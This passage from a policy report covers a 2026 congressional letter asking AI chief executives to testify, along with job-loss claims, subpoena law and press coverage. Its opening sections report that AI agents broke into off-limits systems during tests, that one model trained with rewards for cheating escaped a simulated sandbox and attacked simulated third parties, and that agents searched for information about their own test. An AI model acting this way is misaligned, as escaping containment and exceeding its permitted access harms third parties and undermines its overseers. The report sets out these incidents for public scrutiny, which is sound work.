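There is also evidence that the behaviour comes partly from how companies train models. If so, closing one faulty connection won't remove it. OpenAI found that attempts to probe off-limits systems became more common during one of the training runs behind its prototype, partly because the training rewarded them. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed exercises in which cheating could earn a reward. In later tests, the model broke out of a simulated sandbox and attacked simulated third parties. None of the ordinary Claude models that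 Anthropic put through the same tests behaved as badly.

Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that AI companies could no longer guarantee that their agents would stay inside a test environment, and that researchers did not expect stronger security controls alone to prevent a repeat of the incidents.

One argument against the comparison is that the models had been told to hack something, and many of OpenAI's agents faced problems that may have had no solution. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI had also let some agents do far more reasoning than it allows for customers. The Hugging Face incident is an especially weak precedent for an attack on a hospital, because the agents were looking for information about their own test.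 The known damage was also limited, with no reported interruption to an essential service.

Released products have protections that these tests lacked. OpenAI reran ExploitGym with the instructions and surrounding software from its products, and found that the models' tendency to break into off-limits infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100. Anthropic found that the classifiers on one of its released models, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked all three incidents it had studied in depth. A separate safeguard in its coding product would have blocked two of the three.

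These effects are large, but they come from tests the companies ran themselves afterward, and OpenAI described some of its results as preliminary. Casar complained that nobody outside Anthropic could evaluate its assurance about safeguards while it withheld the logs. The one published transcript only partly addresses this complaint.

The comparison with released products also doesn't address some of the members' concern, because a classifier that a company has switched off for a test can't protect a hospital. The distinction between tests and products is imperfect too, since Anthropic gives some partners access to Mythos 5 without its cyber safeguards.

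In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of attempts. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30 per cent, and only after writing that their surroundings were simulated, which this time was true. Anthropic is therefore cautious about what the figures imply for real systems.

OpenAI has issued a warning similar to the members', but about a different danger. The company expects criminals and other attackers to use groups of agents deliberately, and it considers such attacks a credible near-term threat to large organisations. Banks and hospitals would be obvious targets. The members' phrase "this sort of instability" fits only accidents, such as a company's own test going wrong, and preventing those is a different problem from stopping a criminal who directs agents at a bank.

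Accidents like these could plausibly reach a hospital or a bank, and the members hedged their claims with "may" and "could". They offered less support for the idea that regulation is what would prevent this. The measures OpenAI and Anthropic adopted afterwards are mostly ordinary engineering, such as cutting off internet access by default, confirming that a task can be solved and watching runs live. A law could require these steps of every developer and testing firm, including those that have not yet had an embarrassing incident. The members did not make that argument in the letter, and the incidents alone cannot show whether companies would keep up the precautions without a law.

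## Does the letter's argument about jobs hold up?

Casar and colleagues claimed that AI threatens millions of American workers, that executives have forecast unemployment unseen since the Great Depression, and that companies have attributed layoffs to AI. The claims about forecasts and layoffs are roughly true, and they are fairly easy to check because they concern what people have said. Whether AI threatens millions of jobs is much harder to determine.

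### What the executives predicted

The members almost certainly had Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in mind. In May 2025, he said AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within one to five years, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). That period ends in May 2030. Three days before the letter, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), from Rep. Greg Casar's office, made the same comparison with the Great Depression and attributed it to Amodei alone.

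Gizmodo's *What Happens If AI Causes 25% Unemployment?* notes that US unemployment reached 25 per cent in 1933. It reached 10 per cent in October 2009, after the financial crisis, and 14.8 per cent in April 2020, during the pandemic, which was the highest rate in monthly figures that go back to 1948. The bottom of Amodei's range would therefore match the 2009 rate. Only the part of his range from about 15 to 20 per cent fits the members' wording, and even 20 per cent is below the 1933 peak.

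One could reasonably leave out April 2020, because most of the unemployed that month were on temporary layoff and the rate soon fell. The wording would then fit any rate above the 10.8 per cent of late 1982, which is most of the range. Anthropic (2026) itself calls 10 per cent "recession-level disruption" in a June policy framework. The framework sets out government responses to three levels of unemployment, the highest above historical peaks, but the company wrote that it could not say how much displacement to expect.

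Amodei has also changed his emphasis several times. In January 2026 he repeated the prediction about entry-level jobs. By May he was more optimistic, according to *Anthropic's head of economics just explained* (Lichtenberg, 2026). He said that if AI automated 90 per cent of a job, the remaining 10 per cent would expand to fill people's time and make them about ten times as productive. In June he was more pessimistic again and said lasting job losses might be "an intrinsic property of the technology".

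The members wrote "AI CEOs", and the plural is harder to support. Sam Altman had predicted that customer service jobs would soon be "totally, totally gone", according to The Next Web's *Sam Altman says an AI jobs apocalypse is unlikely*, but that prediction covers only one occupation. On 26 May 2026, eleven weeks before the letter, he told a conference in Sydney that AI would not cause a global "jobs apocalypse". Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman says AI unlikely to lead to 'jobs apocalypse'* (2026) quotes him as "delighted to be wrong" about the white-collar jobs he had expected AI to eliminate by then. Axios wrote in 2025 that other leading executives shared Amodei's concern, but they did so privately, so the report can't be checked against their public statements.

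A month after the letter, Anthropic's economists published a model of the US economy in 2030. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* presents it as three scenarios. In two, unemployment stays within its historical range. In the extreme scenario, AI does nearly all office work on its own, the economy grows by 15 per cent a year, and nearly a fifth of office workers have no job, according to Euronews' *Anthropic says AI could bring both 15% growth and mass unemployment* (2026).

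Office and other knowledge workers make up about 62 per cent of the model's workforce today, so the figure would be very roughly 12 per cent of all workers. If this arithmetic is about right, the economists' worst case is near the bottom of their chief executive's range. Unemployment would be higher than in 2009 but lower than in April 2020. The model leaves out recessions, government responses and highly capable robots, and some of the outside economists who reviewed it thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment.

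### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

Evidence supports the members' statement that companies were "citing" AI. By May 2026, Coinbase, Block, Pinterest and Shopify had all linked staff restructurings to it, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026). The consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which tallies announced job cuts, found that employers attributed nearly 55,000 US layoffs in 2025 to AI, the Miami Herald reports.

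These numbers are weak evidence of what AI has done, because employers choose which reason to give for job cuts. Investors probably prefer to hear that a company is becoming more efficient with AI than that it hired too many people. Blaming AI for cuts made for other reasons is common enough to have a name, "AI washing". Sophia Velastegui, formerly Microsoft's chief AI officer, told Axios that AI was becoming the convenient explanation for any reduction in staff.

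She also pointed out that AI is expensive and that layoffs help pay for it. Meta, for instance, laid off nearly 8,000 people after projecting at least $125 billion of capital spending on AI for the year. People laid off to pay for data centres lose their jobs because of AI, whether or not AI can do their work.

The count could also understate AI's effect. A company can stop recruiting graduates without laying anyone off, and researchers have found the clearest signs of change in hiring.

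### What the employment data show

The most detailed evidence came out two days after the letter. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other employers. It follows a fixed set of firms, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees, from January 2021 to June 2026, and sorts occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could affect.

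Researchers found no widespread displacement of workers at the firms they studied. Total employment at those firms rose about 6 per cent between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. It rose about 4 per cent even in the group of occupations most exposed to AI.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups of jobs and grew about 10 per cent in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). This gap was 15 per cent in July 2025. There was no comparable gap among experienced workers. The gap among young workers came mainly from firms hiring fewer of them, with little sign that more were losing their jobs.

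Some details point to AI as a cause. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, while employment was flat or rising where people use it more to assist their work. The gap remained when the researchers left out technology firms, and it kept widening long after interest rates had peaked.

Even so, Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they have not measured AI's causal effect. Some of the divergence predates ChatGPT, and the divergence shrinks when they account for education. It is also larger in the ADP data, which over-represent big firms, than in national surveys. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) add in a summary of the work, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, that estimates allowing for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to the choice of method.

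The Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, found that AI has had little effect on jobs. Its researchers used the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly household survey, to look for unusual changes since ChatGPT's release. They found no significant change through March 2026 in the mix of occupations or in how long people from jobs highly exposed to AI stayed unemployed (Fortune, 2026).

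Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, came to a similar conclusion in July, which put him at odds with Amodei. Lichtenberg reports that McCrory found unemployment had not risen faster among workers whose tasks people often use Claude to automate. McCrory did not expect AI to noticeably raise unemployment within a year, although he too saw weaker hiring of young people in exposed jobs.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that household surveys include too few young people in exposed occupations to track them precisely. Also, a graduate who never gets a first programming job doesn't count as an unemployed programmer, so a comparison by occupation could easily miss the people most affected.

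The national figures show no crisis. Unemployment was 4.2 per cent in June 2026, and there were about as many job openings as unemployed people. Lichtenberg reports that employment among people of prime working age was close to its highest level in decades. *奥特曼认错、阿莫迪改口* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI had eliminated a net 16,000 US jobs a month over the previous year. At that rate, net losses would take more than five years to reach one million jobs.

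AI had not displaced millions of Americans by August 2026, but the members claimed only that it "threatens" to. The best support for that claim is what AI can already do. The Miami Herald cites a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study which found that AI could perform the work of 11.7 per cent of the US labour market. That would amount to millions of jobs if employers replaced people wherever they could.

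McCrory says they haven't because Claude doesn't handle all the tasks of any occupation, and because complex work still needs people to direct the AI and catch its mistakes. Better models could weaken that protection, and we can't tell how quickly from payroll data that end in June 2026. The members' claim is reasonable as a warning, but it would have been more persuasive if they had mentioned young workers, for whom there is already some evidence of harm.

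### Casar's own plans

Casar had been working on AI and jobs before the letter. On 24 June he and Rep. Valerie Foushee proposed that the Government Accountability Office, which does research for Congress, study AI's effects on the workforce since 2022, according to a release from Foushee's office, *Reps. Foushee, Casar Introduce AI Workforce Impact Study Act* (2026). The proposal was typical of Congress's approach. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts* counted six bills on the subject in the year to mid-March 2026, which concentrated on collecting data and supporting training.

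The bill that Casar, Foushee and Sara Jacobs of California announced on 7 August goes much further. It would tax large AI companies and spend the money, through a new Work Protection Administration, on public jobs in areas such as house building, infrastructure, child care and elder care. (The official record, U.S. Congress' *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), dates the bill's introduction to 6 August.)

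Each company would pay the higher of two amounts, one based on the value of the tokens it sells and the other on its revenue from AI services. Tokens are the small pieces of text or other data that a model processes. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) gives the starting rates as 2 per cent on tokens and 3 per cent on revenue while unemployment is at or below 5 per cent. The rates would rise with unemployment, so the programme could grow as more people needed work.

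This makes the bill partly insurance against the forecasts coming true, but companies would pay the basic tax even if they didn't. Casar's office also argues that the tax would save some jobs directly, by offsetting the tax advantage companies get from automating work.

Amodei has made similar suggestions. In 2025 he told Axios that the government might take about 3 per cent of the revenue from each use of a model and redistribute it, though he said this was not in his economic interest. In June 2026 he called for taxes on AI companies to fund a universal basic income, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026). Casar would spend the money on jobs instead of cash payments. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI told Osmonbekov whether it supported the taxes proposed in Congress.

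On 29 October, Casar addressed the opposite risk, that the AI boom might collapse. He and Maxine Waters of California introduced a resolution against any bailout of insolvent AI companies or their executives, according to the Congressional Progressive Caucus' *Reps. Casar, Waters Lead Democratic Resolution Opposing A.I. Bubble Bailout* (2026). The resolution calls for federal money to go instead to creating jobs, unemployment insurance, and food and housing assistance. Ramirez, Foushee, Jesús García and Tlaib, who had signed the letter to Johnson, joined them.

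The bill prepares for AI working so well that employers need fewer people, while the resolution prepares for AI companies failing and causing an economic crisis. In both cases Casar wants the public to protect workers and the industry to bear its own costs. The letter's paragraph on jobs fits that programme well.

### Do jobs belong in the same hearing?

Adding jobs to the request gives the House a better reason to call chief executives and not just their engineers. Amodei made the forecasts himself, and he and Altman now disagree about them in public. Members could ask each man what his company's internal projections show, and ask Amodei why he is much more worried than his head of economics. They could also ask both men whether they would accept Casar's tax.

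Jobs may also interest more voters than a break-in at a website for AI developers. Common Dreams cites a June poll in which 73 per cent of working-class voters worried that AI would lead to job losses, although Working Families Power, a progressive group, commissioned the poll.

On the other hand, members get only a few minutes each to question a witness, and asking about unemployment in 2030 would leave less time for missing logs or late warnings. An executive would probably much rather discuss the future of work than explain why nobody noticed an attack. The two subjects also tend to go to different committees. The House sent Casar's tax bill to Education and Workforce and to Ways and Means, which handles taxes, while the Homeland Security Committee had asked OpenAI for a security briefing.

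The letter's evidence about jobs is also weaker than its evidence about the break-ins. OpenAI and Anthropic had admitted the break-ins, but economists still disagree about AI's effect on jobs. A Speaker reluctant to hold hearings could respond only to the jobs argument and ignore the rest of the letter.

The issue of jobs need not have deterred Republicans, however. Osmonbekov describes a Senate bill, with two sponsors from each party, that would improve federal tracking of AI-related layoffs, and a bipartisan House proposal for a retraining tax credit. Republicans would find it harder to accept a new tax on AI companies, which Casar had announced a proposal for three days earlier.

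The paragraph on jobs probably weakens the letter slightly, since the incidents were enough to justify a hearing on their own. The disagreement between Amodei, Altman and the economists deserves a separate hearing, with labour economists as witnesses.

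## Can the Speaker make a company's chief executive testify?

The Speaker can't make a chief executive testify by himself, because House committees call witnesses and their chairs make most of the decisions. Mike Johnson could encourage a chair to invite Sam Altman or Dario Amodei, but he couldn't put either man on a witness list. He would have had a formal role if either had defied a subpoena. Casar and colleagues seem to have understood this, since they asked Johnson to work with the committees of jurisdiction.

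### How a hearing comes about

A committee's chair generally controls its hearing schedule and agenda, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2025). House Rule XI requires a week's public notice, which the chair can shorten if the ranking member agrees. Committees can also meet while the House is away. A chair who supported the letter's request could therefore have announced a hearing on 10 August and held it on 17 August, during the recess.

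Next, the committee invites its witnesses. Most accept because they see a hearing as a chance to publicise their views, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2015). They usually submit a written statement beforehand. Private witnesses must also disclose any federal grants and contracts related to the hearing's subject that they or the company they represent received in the past three years, according to the Service's *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings* (2025).

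Hearings are open unless the committee votes to close one, for example because the testimony would endanger national security. That exception could apply to testimony about how an AI agent broke into a network. Each member who wants to question a witness gets five minutes. The Oversight Committee had 26 Republican and 21 Democratic seats in September 2025, according to the roll call in the House Oversight Committee's *Motion to Table Khanna Motion to Subpoena Brendan Carr* (2025), so a full round of questions there would take almost four hours. Committees can also let a few members ask questions for longer, with equal time for each party.

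A committee chair can order a deposition, which is private questioning under oath, often by the committee's lawyers. In this Congress, the House has given that power to the chair of every standing committee except Rules. A deposition would probably suit technical questions better than a hearing, but it wouldn't be the public session the signers wanted.

### What happens if an executive refuses

If a witness turns down an invitation, the committee can issue a subpoena. House committees have members from both parties, but the majority doesn't need the minority's consent to issue one. Most chairs can do so alone, according to the Congressional Research Service's *A Survey of House and Senate Committee Rules on Subpoenas* (2026). Many must first notify or consult the ranking member, who can object but can't block the subpoena. Gizmodo's account of the letter correctly reported that Johnson had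 no power to subpoena anyone, but was wrong to add that only "bipartisan" committees had that power.

"Bipartisan" better describes the subpoena process in the Senate, where most committee chairs need the ranking member's agreement or a committee vote. A few House committees, such as Armed Services and Veterans' Affairs, also require a vote, but the majority party can win it without minority support.

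A subpoena must have a legislative purpose, meaning it must relate to something Congress could legislate on. The Congressional Research Service (2026), in its manual on oversight, calls this test generous, and a committee doesn't need to have a bill in mind. The letter's question about which rules would prevent a repeat would pass easily. Its question about negligence is a little more open to challenge, because Congress may not use a subpoena to put someone on trial, but courts rarely question a committee's motives.

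An executive who thinks a subpoena is invalid generally can't sue to stop it. He has to refuse to comply and raise his objection when Congress tries to enforce it, which it can do in three ways:

- **Criminal contempt.** The committee reports the refusal to the House, and if the House approves, the Speaker certifies the case to a federal prosecutor. Wilful refusal is a misdemeanour with a maximum sentence of one year in prison. A conviction punishes the witness but doesn't necessarily produce the testimony.
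- **A civil lawsuit.** The House asks a federal court to order the witness to comply. Anyone who still refuses risks contempt of court.
- **Inherent contempt.** The House sends its own Sergeant at Arms to arrest the witness and can detain him until he cooperates. Neither chamber appears to have used this power since the 1930s.

Criminal contempt depends on the Justice Department, which says it can decline to prosecute. Its refusals have mostly involved officials acting on a president's orders, a defence that a company executive wouldn't have. The House's right to sue to enforce a subpoena is less secure than the Senate's, because Congress has passed a law authorising such lawsuits by the Senate but not by the House. Courts have still allowed House committees to sue, even against executive branch officials.

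The closest recent precedent comes from the Senate. In September 2024, a Senate committee approved two resolutions against the chief executive of Steward Health Care, a private hospital company, and the Senate then referred him for prosecution and authorised a lawsuit to make him testify, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Contempt Actions in the 118th Congress* (2025). Congress can pursue a business leader this way, but it rarely does. Arnold & Porter's *The Midterm Elections Are Coming*, a law firm's advice to companies from April 2026, notes that companies usually negotiate over the scope and timing of a demand and that a contempt vote takes political will and floor time.

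Altman and Amodei would probably have testified without a subpoena if a Republican chair had invited them. Their companies both expected to sell shares to the public, and neither man would have wanted to explain a contempt vote to investors.

### What the Speaker can do

Any committee chair with jurisdiction could have called the hearing without Johnson's permission, although a chair might hesitate if the Speaker objected. The Next Web wrote in its headline that only Johnson could make the hearing happen, but its article was more accurate because it also mentioned the Republican committee chairs.

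Democrats had already tried to use Johnson's influence to get a hearing. In February 2025, two members of the Ways and Means Committee, Judy Chu and Gwen Moore, confronted him about the access that Elon Musk's team had to the Treasury's payment system. Musk was then leading the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting effort. The next day, they wrote to Johnson to thank him for agreeing that their committee would hold a hearing the following week. According to Talking Points Memo's *Dems Suggest They Got Johnson To Commit To Hearing*, his office had not publicly confirmed any such promise, and the committee's Democrats were still waiting for a notice.

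Two months later, Pocan, Min and Carson (2025) led a letter asking Johnson to arrange a briefing from Musk for all members of Congress. Nine of its 56 signers, including Casar, also signed the August 2026 letter. Writing to the Speaker is thus fairly routine for the minority party, which chairs no committees. A letter takes little effort and puts the request on the public record, even if the Speaker ignores it.

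Johnson could also have backed a select committee, a temporary panel that the House creates by resolution for a particular subject and can give subpoena power. The House already had a select committee on competition with China, whose chair could issue subpoenas alone. A select committee on AI could have covered both the break-ins and the jobs question, which would otherwise go to different committees. But it would have needed a majority vote in the House and expired with the Congress in early January, less than five months after the letter.

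The Speaker's formal powers matter most after a witness has refused to comply. He strongly influences which contempt resolutions reach the floor, and he certifies those that pass. In 2023 and 2024, House committees recommended contempt action against three people whose cases the full House never took up. The Speaker also sits on the Bipartisan Legal Advisory Group, a panel of House leaders that can authorise a committee to sue over a subpoena. An executive who knew that Johnson opposed enforcement would have less reason to fear a subpoena from a House committee chair.

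### Which committees could have held it?

House Rule X divides subjects among the committees, and a committee can't compel testimony on a subject outside its jurisdiction. In *United States v. Rumely* (1953), the Supreme Court sided with a witness who had been convicted of contempt, finding that the committee had gone beyond the subject the House had assigned it. At least four committees could have claimed jurisdiction over the AI incidents, and Republicans chaired all of them.

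| Committee | Chair | Claim to the subject | Chair's duty before issuing a subpoena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homeland Security | Andrew Garbarino, New York | Cybersecurity and the protection of infrastructure | Notify the ranking member, and consult 24 hours ahead where practicable |
| Energy and Commerce | Brett Guthrie, Kentucky | Interstate commerce, communications and consumer protection | Notify the ranking member, and consult 72 hours ahead where practicable |
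| Oversight and Government Reform | James Comer, Kentucky | Power to investigate almost any subject | None in the committee's subpoena rule |
| Science, Space, and Technology | Brian Babin, Texas | Research and technical standards | Notify the ranking member, and consult 24 hours ahead where practicable |

The Homeland Security Committee was the most natural choice, because Ramirez and Andy Ogles had already asked OpenAI for a briefing. The Oversight Committee had the broadest powers and the most members who had signed the letter.

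Because of the overlap, the signers needed only one of the four chairs to agree, but each chair could also more easily leave the matter to someone else. The letter named no committee, so it put no particular chair under pressure to reply.

### What Democrats could do without a chair

The simplest option was to write to the companies, as Casar had already done. Any member of Congress may ask a company for information, but the company has no legal duty to answer unless it receives a subpoena, as Gibson Dunn's *The Power to Investigate* explains. Members can also hold an informal forum, which may look like a hearing, but they cannot compel witnesses to attend or put them under oath. Independent experts would probably accept an invitation, but chief executives have little reason to.

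Once a chair has called a hearing, the "minority witness rule" lets a majority of the committee's minority-party members demand at least one day for witnesses they choose, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2025). They seldom have to use the rule, because chairs usually agree to invite some of their witnesses.

The rule would have done little to bring in Altman or Amodei, mainly because it applies only when there is already a hearing on the subject. Even then, the chair sets the day, decides whether to administer the oath and can limit testimony to the announced subject. A witness whom the minority invites can also decline, and the committee doesn't have to issue a subpoena.

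Any three members of a committee can ask the chair in writing for a special meeting on a particular matter. If the chair doesn't schedule one, a majority of the committee can call it. On the Oversight Committee with no vacancies, a majority would require all 21 Democrats and three Republicans.

Democrats' most forceful option was a motion to subpoena. A member can make one at a hearing on another subject, and it passes if enough members of the majority are absent or vote with the minority.

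Oversight Democrats tried twice in 2025 to subpoena Elon Musk. On 5 February their ranking member, Gerry Connolly, moved to do so at a hearing on the federal workforce (House Oversight Democrats, *Ranking Member Connolly Motions to Subpoena Elon Musk*, 2025). He seems to have surprised Comer, and Republicans hurried into the room to vote, MeriTalk reported. They defeated the motion 20 to 19. Ro Khanna drew criticism for missing the vote, but his vote would only have produced a tie, and a tied motion fails.

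On 5 June Stephen Lynch, by then the acting ranking member, tried again at a hearing on the government's use of AI. House Oversight Democrats (2025) wrote that Republicans suspended the hearing while they struggled to get their members into the room. Axios' *GOP blocks Democrats' latest effort to subpoena Musk* (2025) reports that Republicans then voted 21 to 20 to table the motion, which kills it without a vote on the subpoena itself. Khanna was present this time. Both votes followed party lines and were close only because of absences.

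Summer Lee had more success on 23 July 2025, when she moved at an Oversight subcommittee hearing to subpoena the Justice Department for its files on Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and sex offender who died in jail in 2019. Three Republicans, Nancy Mace, Scott Perry and Brian Jack, voted with the Democrats, and the motion passed 8 to 2. A subpoena still needs the signature of the chair or a member the committee has designated, and Comer issued this one on 5 August.

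Lee, Lynch and Khanna all signed the letter to Johnson, so the group knew this tactic well. Lee's example is encouraging for them because a few Republicans in a small subcommittee can be enough. But many Republican voters were demanding the Epstein files, and it's unclear whether any Republican felt similar pressure over AI. Ogles had joined Ramirez in asking OpenAI for a briefing, but voting against one's own chair to compel a chief executive to testify is a much bigger step.

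### What an oath adds

The signers wanted the executives to answer under oath. Many committees let the chair decide whether to put witnesses under oath, and most statements to committees are unsworn. Even without an oath, a person who knowingly makes a false statement in a committee's investigation can face up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000 under 18 U.S.C. § 1001.

A witness who lies under oath can also be charged with perjury, but the maximum prison term is the same as for lying without an oath. For perjury, enough members to take testimony, normally two in the House, must also be in the room when the witness makes the false statement. The oath is probably useful mainly because it reminds witnesses of their duty to tell the truth and makes a false answer harder to explain away.

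Replacing the letter with a committee investigation may make a bigger legal difference than putting executives under oath. The law on unsworn statements covers investigations and reviews conducted under the authority of a committee or another office of Congress. A hearing clearly qualifies, but it's less clear that a company's reply to a group of individual members does. A separate law makes it a crime to corruptly obstruct a committee inquiry, including by withholding or destroying documents, which could matter for the logs.

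Congress can't bring these charges itself. A committee can refer a witness to the Justice Department, which decides whether to prosecute. The House Judiciary Committee made such a referral in July 2026 over one passage in a long deposition by the former prosecutor Jack Smith. The department generally has five years to bring charges, so a false statement in September 2026 could still lead to prosecution under the next president.

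A witness under oath can still refuse to answer questions, even under subpoena, by invoking the Fifth Amendment's protection against self-incrimination. Anthony Fauci, the former head of the government's infectious disease institute, did so more than 100 times before a Senate committee on 29 July 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *The Risky Fifth*. Executives might have some grounds to do the same while it remains unclear whether the break-ins violated federal hacking law. A committee can vote by a two-thirds majority to seek a court order compelling the testimony, but prosecutors then can't use that testimony, or evidence derived from it, against the witness, except in a case about lying or contempt.

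The Fifth Amendment privilege against self-incrimination doesn't cover companies. Altman could perhaps refuse to say what he knew, but OpenAI couldn't use the privilege to withhold its logs from a committee that subpoenaed them.

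## How did the Speaker, the White House, the companies and the press respond?

Neither Mike Johnson nor the White House appears to have responded publicly to the letter. OpenAI and Anthropic replied to the written questions that Casar had sent them the same day, but neither seems to have said whether its chief executive would testify. The press covered the letter for about two days, mostly in trade and technology outlets. In September, Johnson met the heads of several large AI companies at the White House rather than before a House committee.

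### Johnson's position before August

On 24 March, months before the letter, Speaker of the House Mike Johnson (2026) promised the Hill and Valley Forum, an annual gathering of technology companies and politicians, that Congress would "regulate only where we must". He wanted a single national framework instead of a patchwork of state laws. He said America would win the AI race if government resisted "the siren song of control" and industry acted as a patriotic partner. MeriTalk's August report on the letter had no direct response from Johnson, but it quoted another line from this speech, about safeguards "without smothering the whole marketplace with red tape".

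On 3 June Johnson told reporters that House Republicans would release a national AI framework the next day, in an effort led by Jay Obernolte of California. Bloomberg Law's *Johnson Expects National AI Framework to Be Released Thursday* (2026) quotes him as wanting one that "does not over-regulate and stifle innovation" but still protects people from potential harms. Semafor described a discussion draft, apparently the same text, by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, answered "It's June" when Semafor asked whether Congress could pass legislation in 2026.

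Johnson also met Sam Altman in early June. According to The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*, Altman was in Washington to ask for more money for the Commerce Department's testing of AI models, and to argue against requiring companies to get government approval before releasing a model. Johnson told CNBC the meeting had been "very good" and "productive", and that they had discussed what a "light touch" framework should look like. Altman probably didn't change Johnson's mind, since Johnson had said much the same in March.

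This position doesn't rule out a hearing. A Speaker who wants to regulate only where necessary still has to find out where regulation is needed, and questioning the companies is one way to do that.

### Trump's remark of 7 August

On the Friday before the letter, Punchbowl News published an interview in which President Trump said that Congress wanted to regulate the AI industry "out of business". Asharq Al-Awsat's *Trump Says Congress Wants to Regulate AI Industry ‘Out of Business’* carries Reuters' account. Reuters repeated the remark three days later in its story on the Democrats' demands, but Trump can't have been reacting to the letter. He was complaining about proposals for new rules, while the nineteen members had asked for a hearing without endorsing any bill.

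Reuters also noted that the administration had said very little in public about the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents. The Next Web reported that Trump had said he wanted guardrails on AI but had warned that too much action could hold American firms back in competition with China.

In June the administration announced that it would ask developers to submit certain models with advanced hacking abilities for government tests before release, according to PYMNTS's *Trump Pushes Back on AI Rules as Congress Weighs Tighter Controls* (2026). The plan was voluntary, and the administration expected to test only a limited number of models. It was still discussing the plan with AI companies in early August.

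As described, this plan would have done little about the accidents that worried the signers. The government would examine a model before the public could use it, but the break-ins had happened earlier, during the developers' own tests.

### Two days of coverage

According to The Next Web, CNBC's Megan Cassella was the first to report the letter. Gizmodo describes her story as an exclusive based on a copy of the text. MLex, a regulatory news service, had published a summary by 14:40 GMT (10:40 a.m. in Washington) on 10 August.

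The outlets that followed covered the letter quite differently. Reuters led with the company letters and mentioned hearings only briefly. Gizmodo presented the letter as an attempt to hold industry leaders to account. Common Dreams, a progressive site, was the most sympathetic and wrote of the industry's "alarming lack of safeguards". Becker's Hospital Review, whose readers run health systems and increasingly use AI agents, highlighted the sentence about hospitals and banks.

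The Next Web offered the most analysis. It called the letter "a routing problem rather than a demand" because the signers could get nothing without Johnson or a Republican chair. Its article described the letters to companies as more useful, since a company could answer them without Republican agreement. This is the closest to published criticism of the letter, and it concerns the letter's chances of success more than its merits.

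The same article complained that almost every report had covered only the letter to Johnson, and called the company letters "the two nobody read". That was an exaggeration, since Reuters had put them first, and Common Dreams, Becker's and MeriTalk had all described them. Gizmodo and MLex did cover only the letter to Johnson.

By 11 August some of the coverage was based on other outlets' reports. Twin Cities News Talk's *House Democrats Urge AI CEOs To Testify On Hacks* (2026) draws on CNBC, Common Dreams and The Next Web and is tagged "ai-assisted". The radio company iHeartRadio ran the piece on several of its stations' websites. MeriTalk's report, online by 12 August, seems to have been one of the last about the letter itself.

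The House Democrats' letter also competed for attention with one that Senator Bernie Sanders sent to three AI chief executives the same Monday. Sanders made the more dramatic demand, telling them to pause development, and most of these outlets covered both letters.

### How a general request came to name two men

Casar and colleagues asked for the chief executives of the largest American AI companies and named nobody. Only some of the reports kept it that general:

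| Outlet | Letters covered | Who should testify, according to the report |
|---|---|---|
| MLex | Speaker letter | Chief executives of the largest US AI companies |
| Gizmodo | Speaker letter | Leaders of top American AI companies |
| Common Dreams | All three | Top executives of leading AI companies |
| The Next Web | All three | Chief executives of the largest AI companies, with Altman as "one of the proposed witnesses" |
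| Twin Cities News Talk | All three | Chief executives of major AI companies, "including OpenAI and Anthropic" |
| Reuters | Company letters | Nobody in particular; Congress should hold hearings |
| Becker's Hospital Review | All three | Chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic in the headline, "AI company CEOs" in the text |
| MeriTalk | All three | Altman and Amodei, by name |

The most likely explanation is that reporters confused the letter to Johnson with Casar's letters to Altman and Amodei. The two outlets that described the request as limited to OpenAI and Anthropic had also covered the letters to those companies. MLex and Gizmodo, which wrote only about the letter to Johnson, kept the general wording. The mistake was easy to make because the members mentioned no other companies.

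A hearing with only Altman and Amodei would mostly cover two companies' mistakes. Members could not question Meta, which had confirmed a break-in of its own, or Google, which might have been able to explain why it had none to report. The original request would have let members ask how the whole industry tests its models.

### No word on testifying

MeriTalk reported that Altman and Amodei had not publicly responded to the letters. *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026) confirmed on 2 September that OpenAI and Anthropic had since answered the written questions. Casar called both answers insufficient, but his press release doesn't mention any offer or refusal to testify.

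Neither man had much reason to raise the subject. The members had written to Johnson, and no committee had invited either man to a hearing. Refusing in advance would have looked bad, and volunteering might have made a hearing more likely.

The companies could also reach Congress through lobbyists. OpenAI and Anthropic together spent $3.17 million on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, according to Twin Cities News Talk, which attributes the figure to The Next Web.

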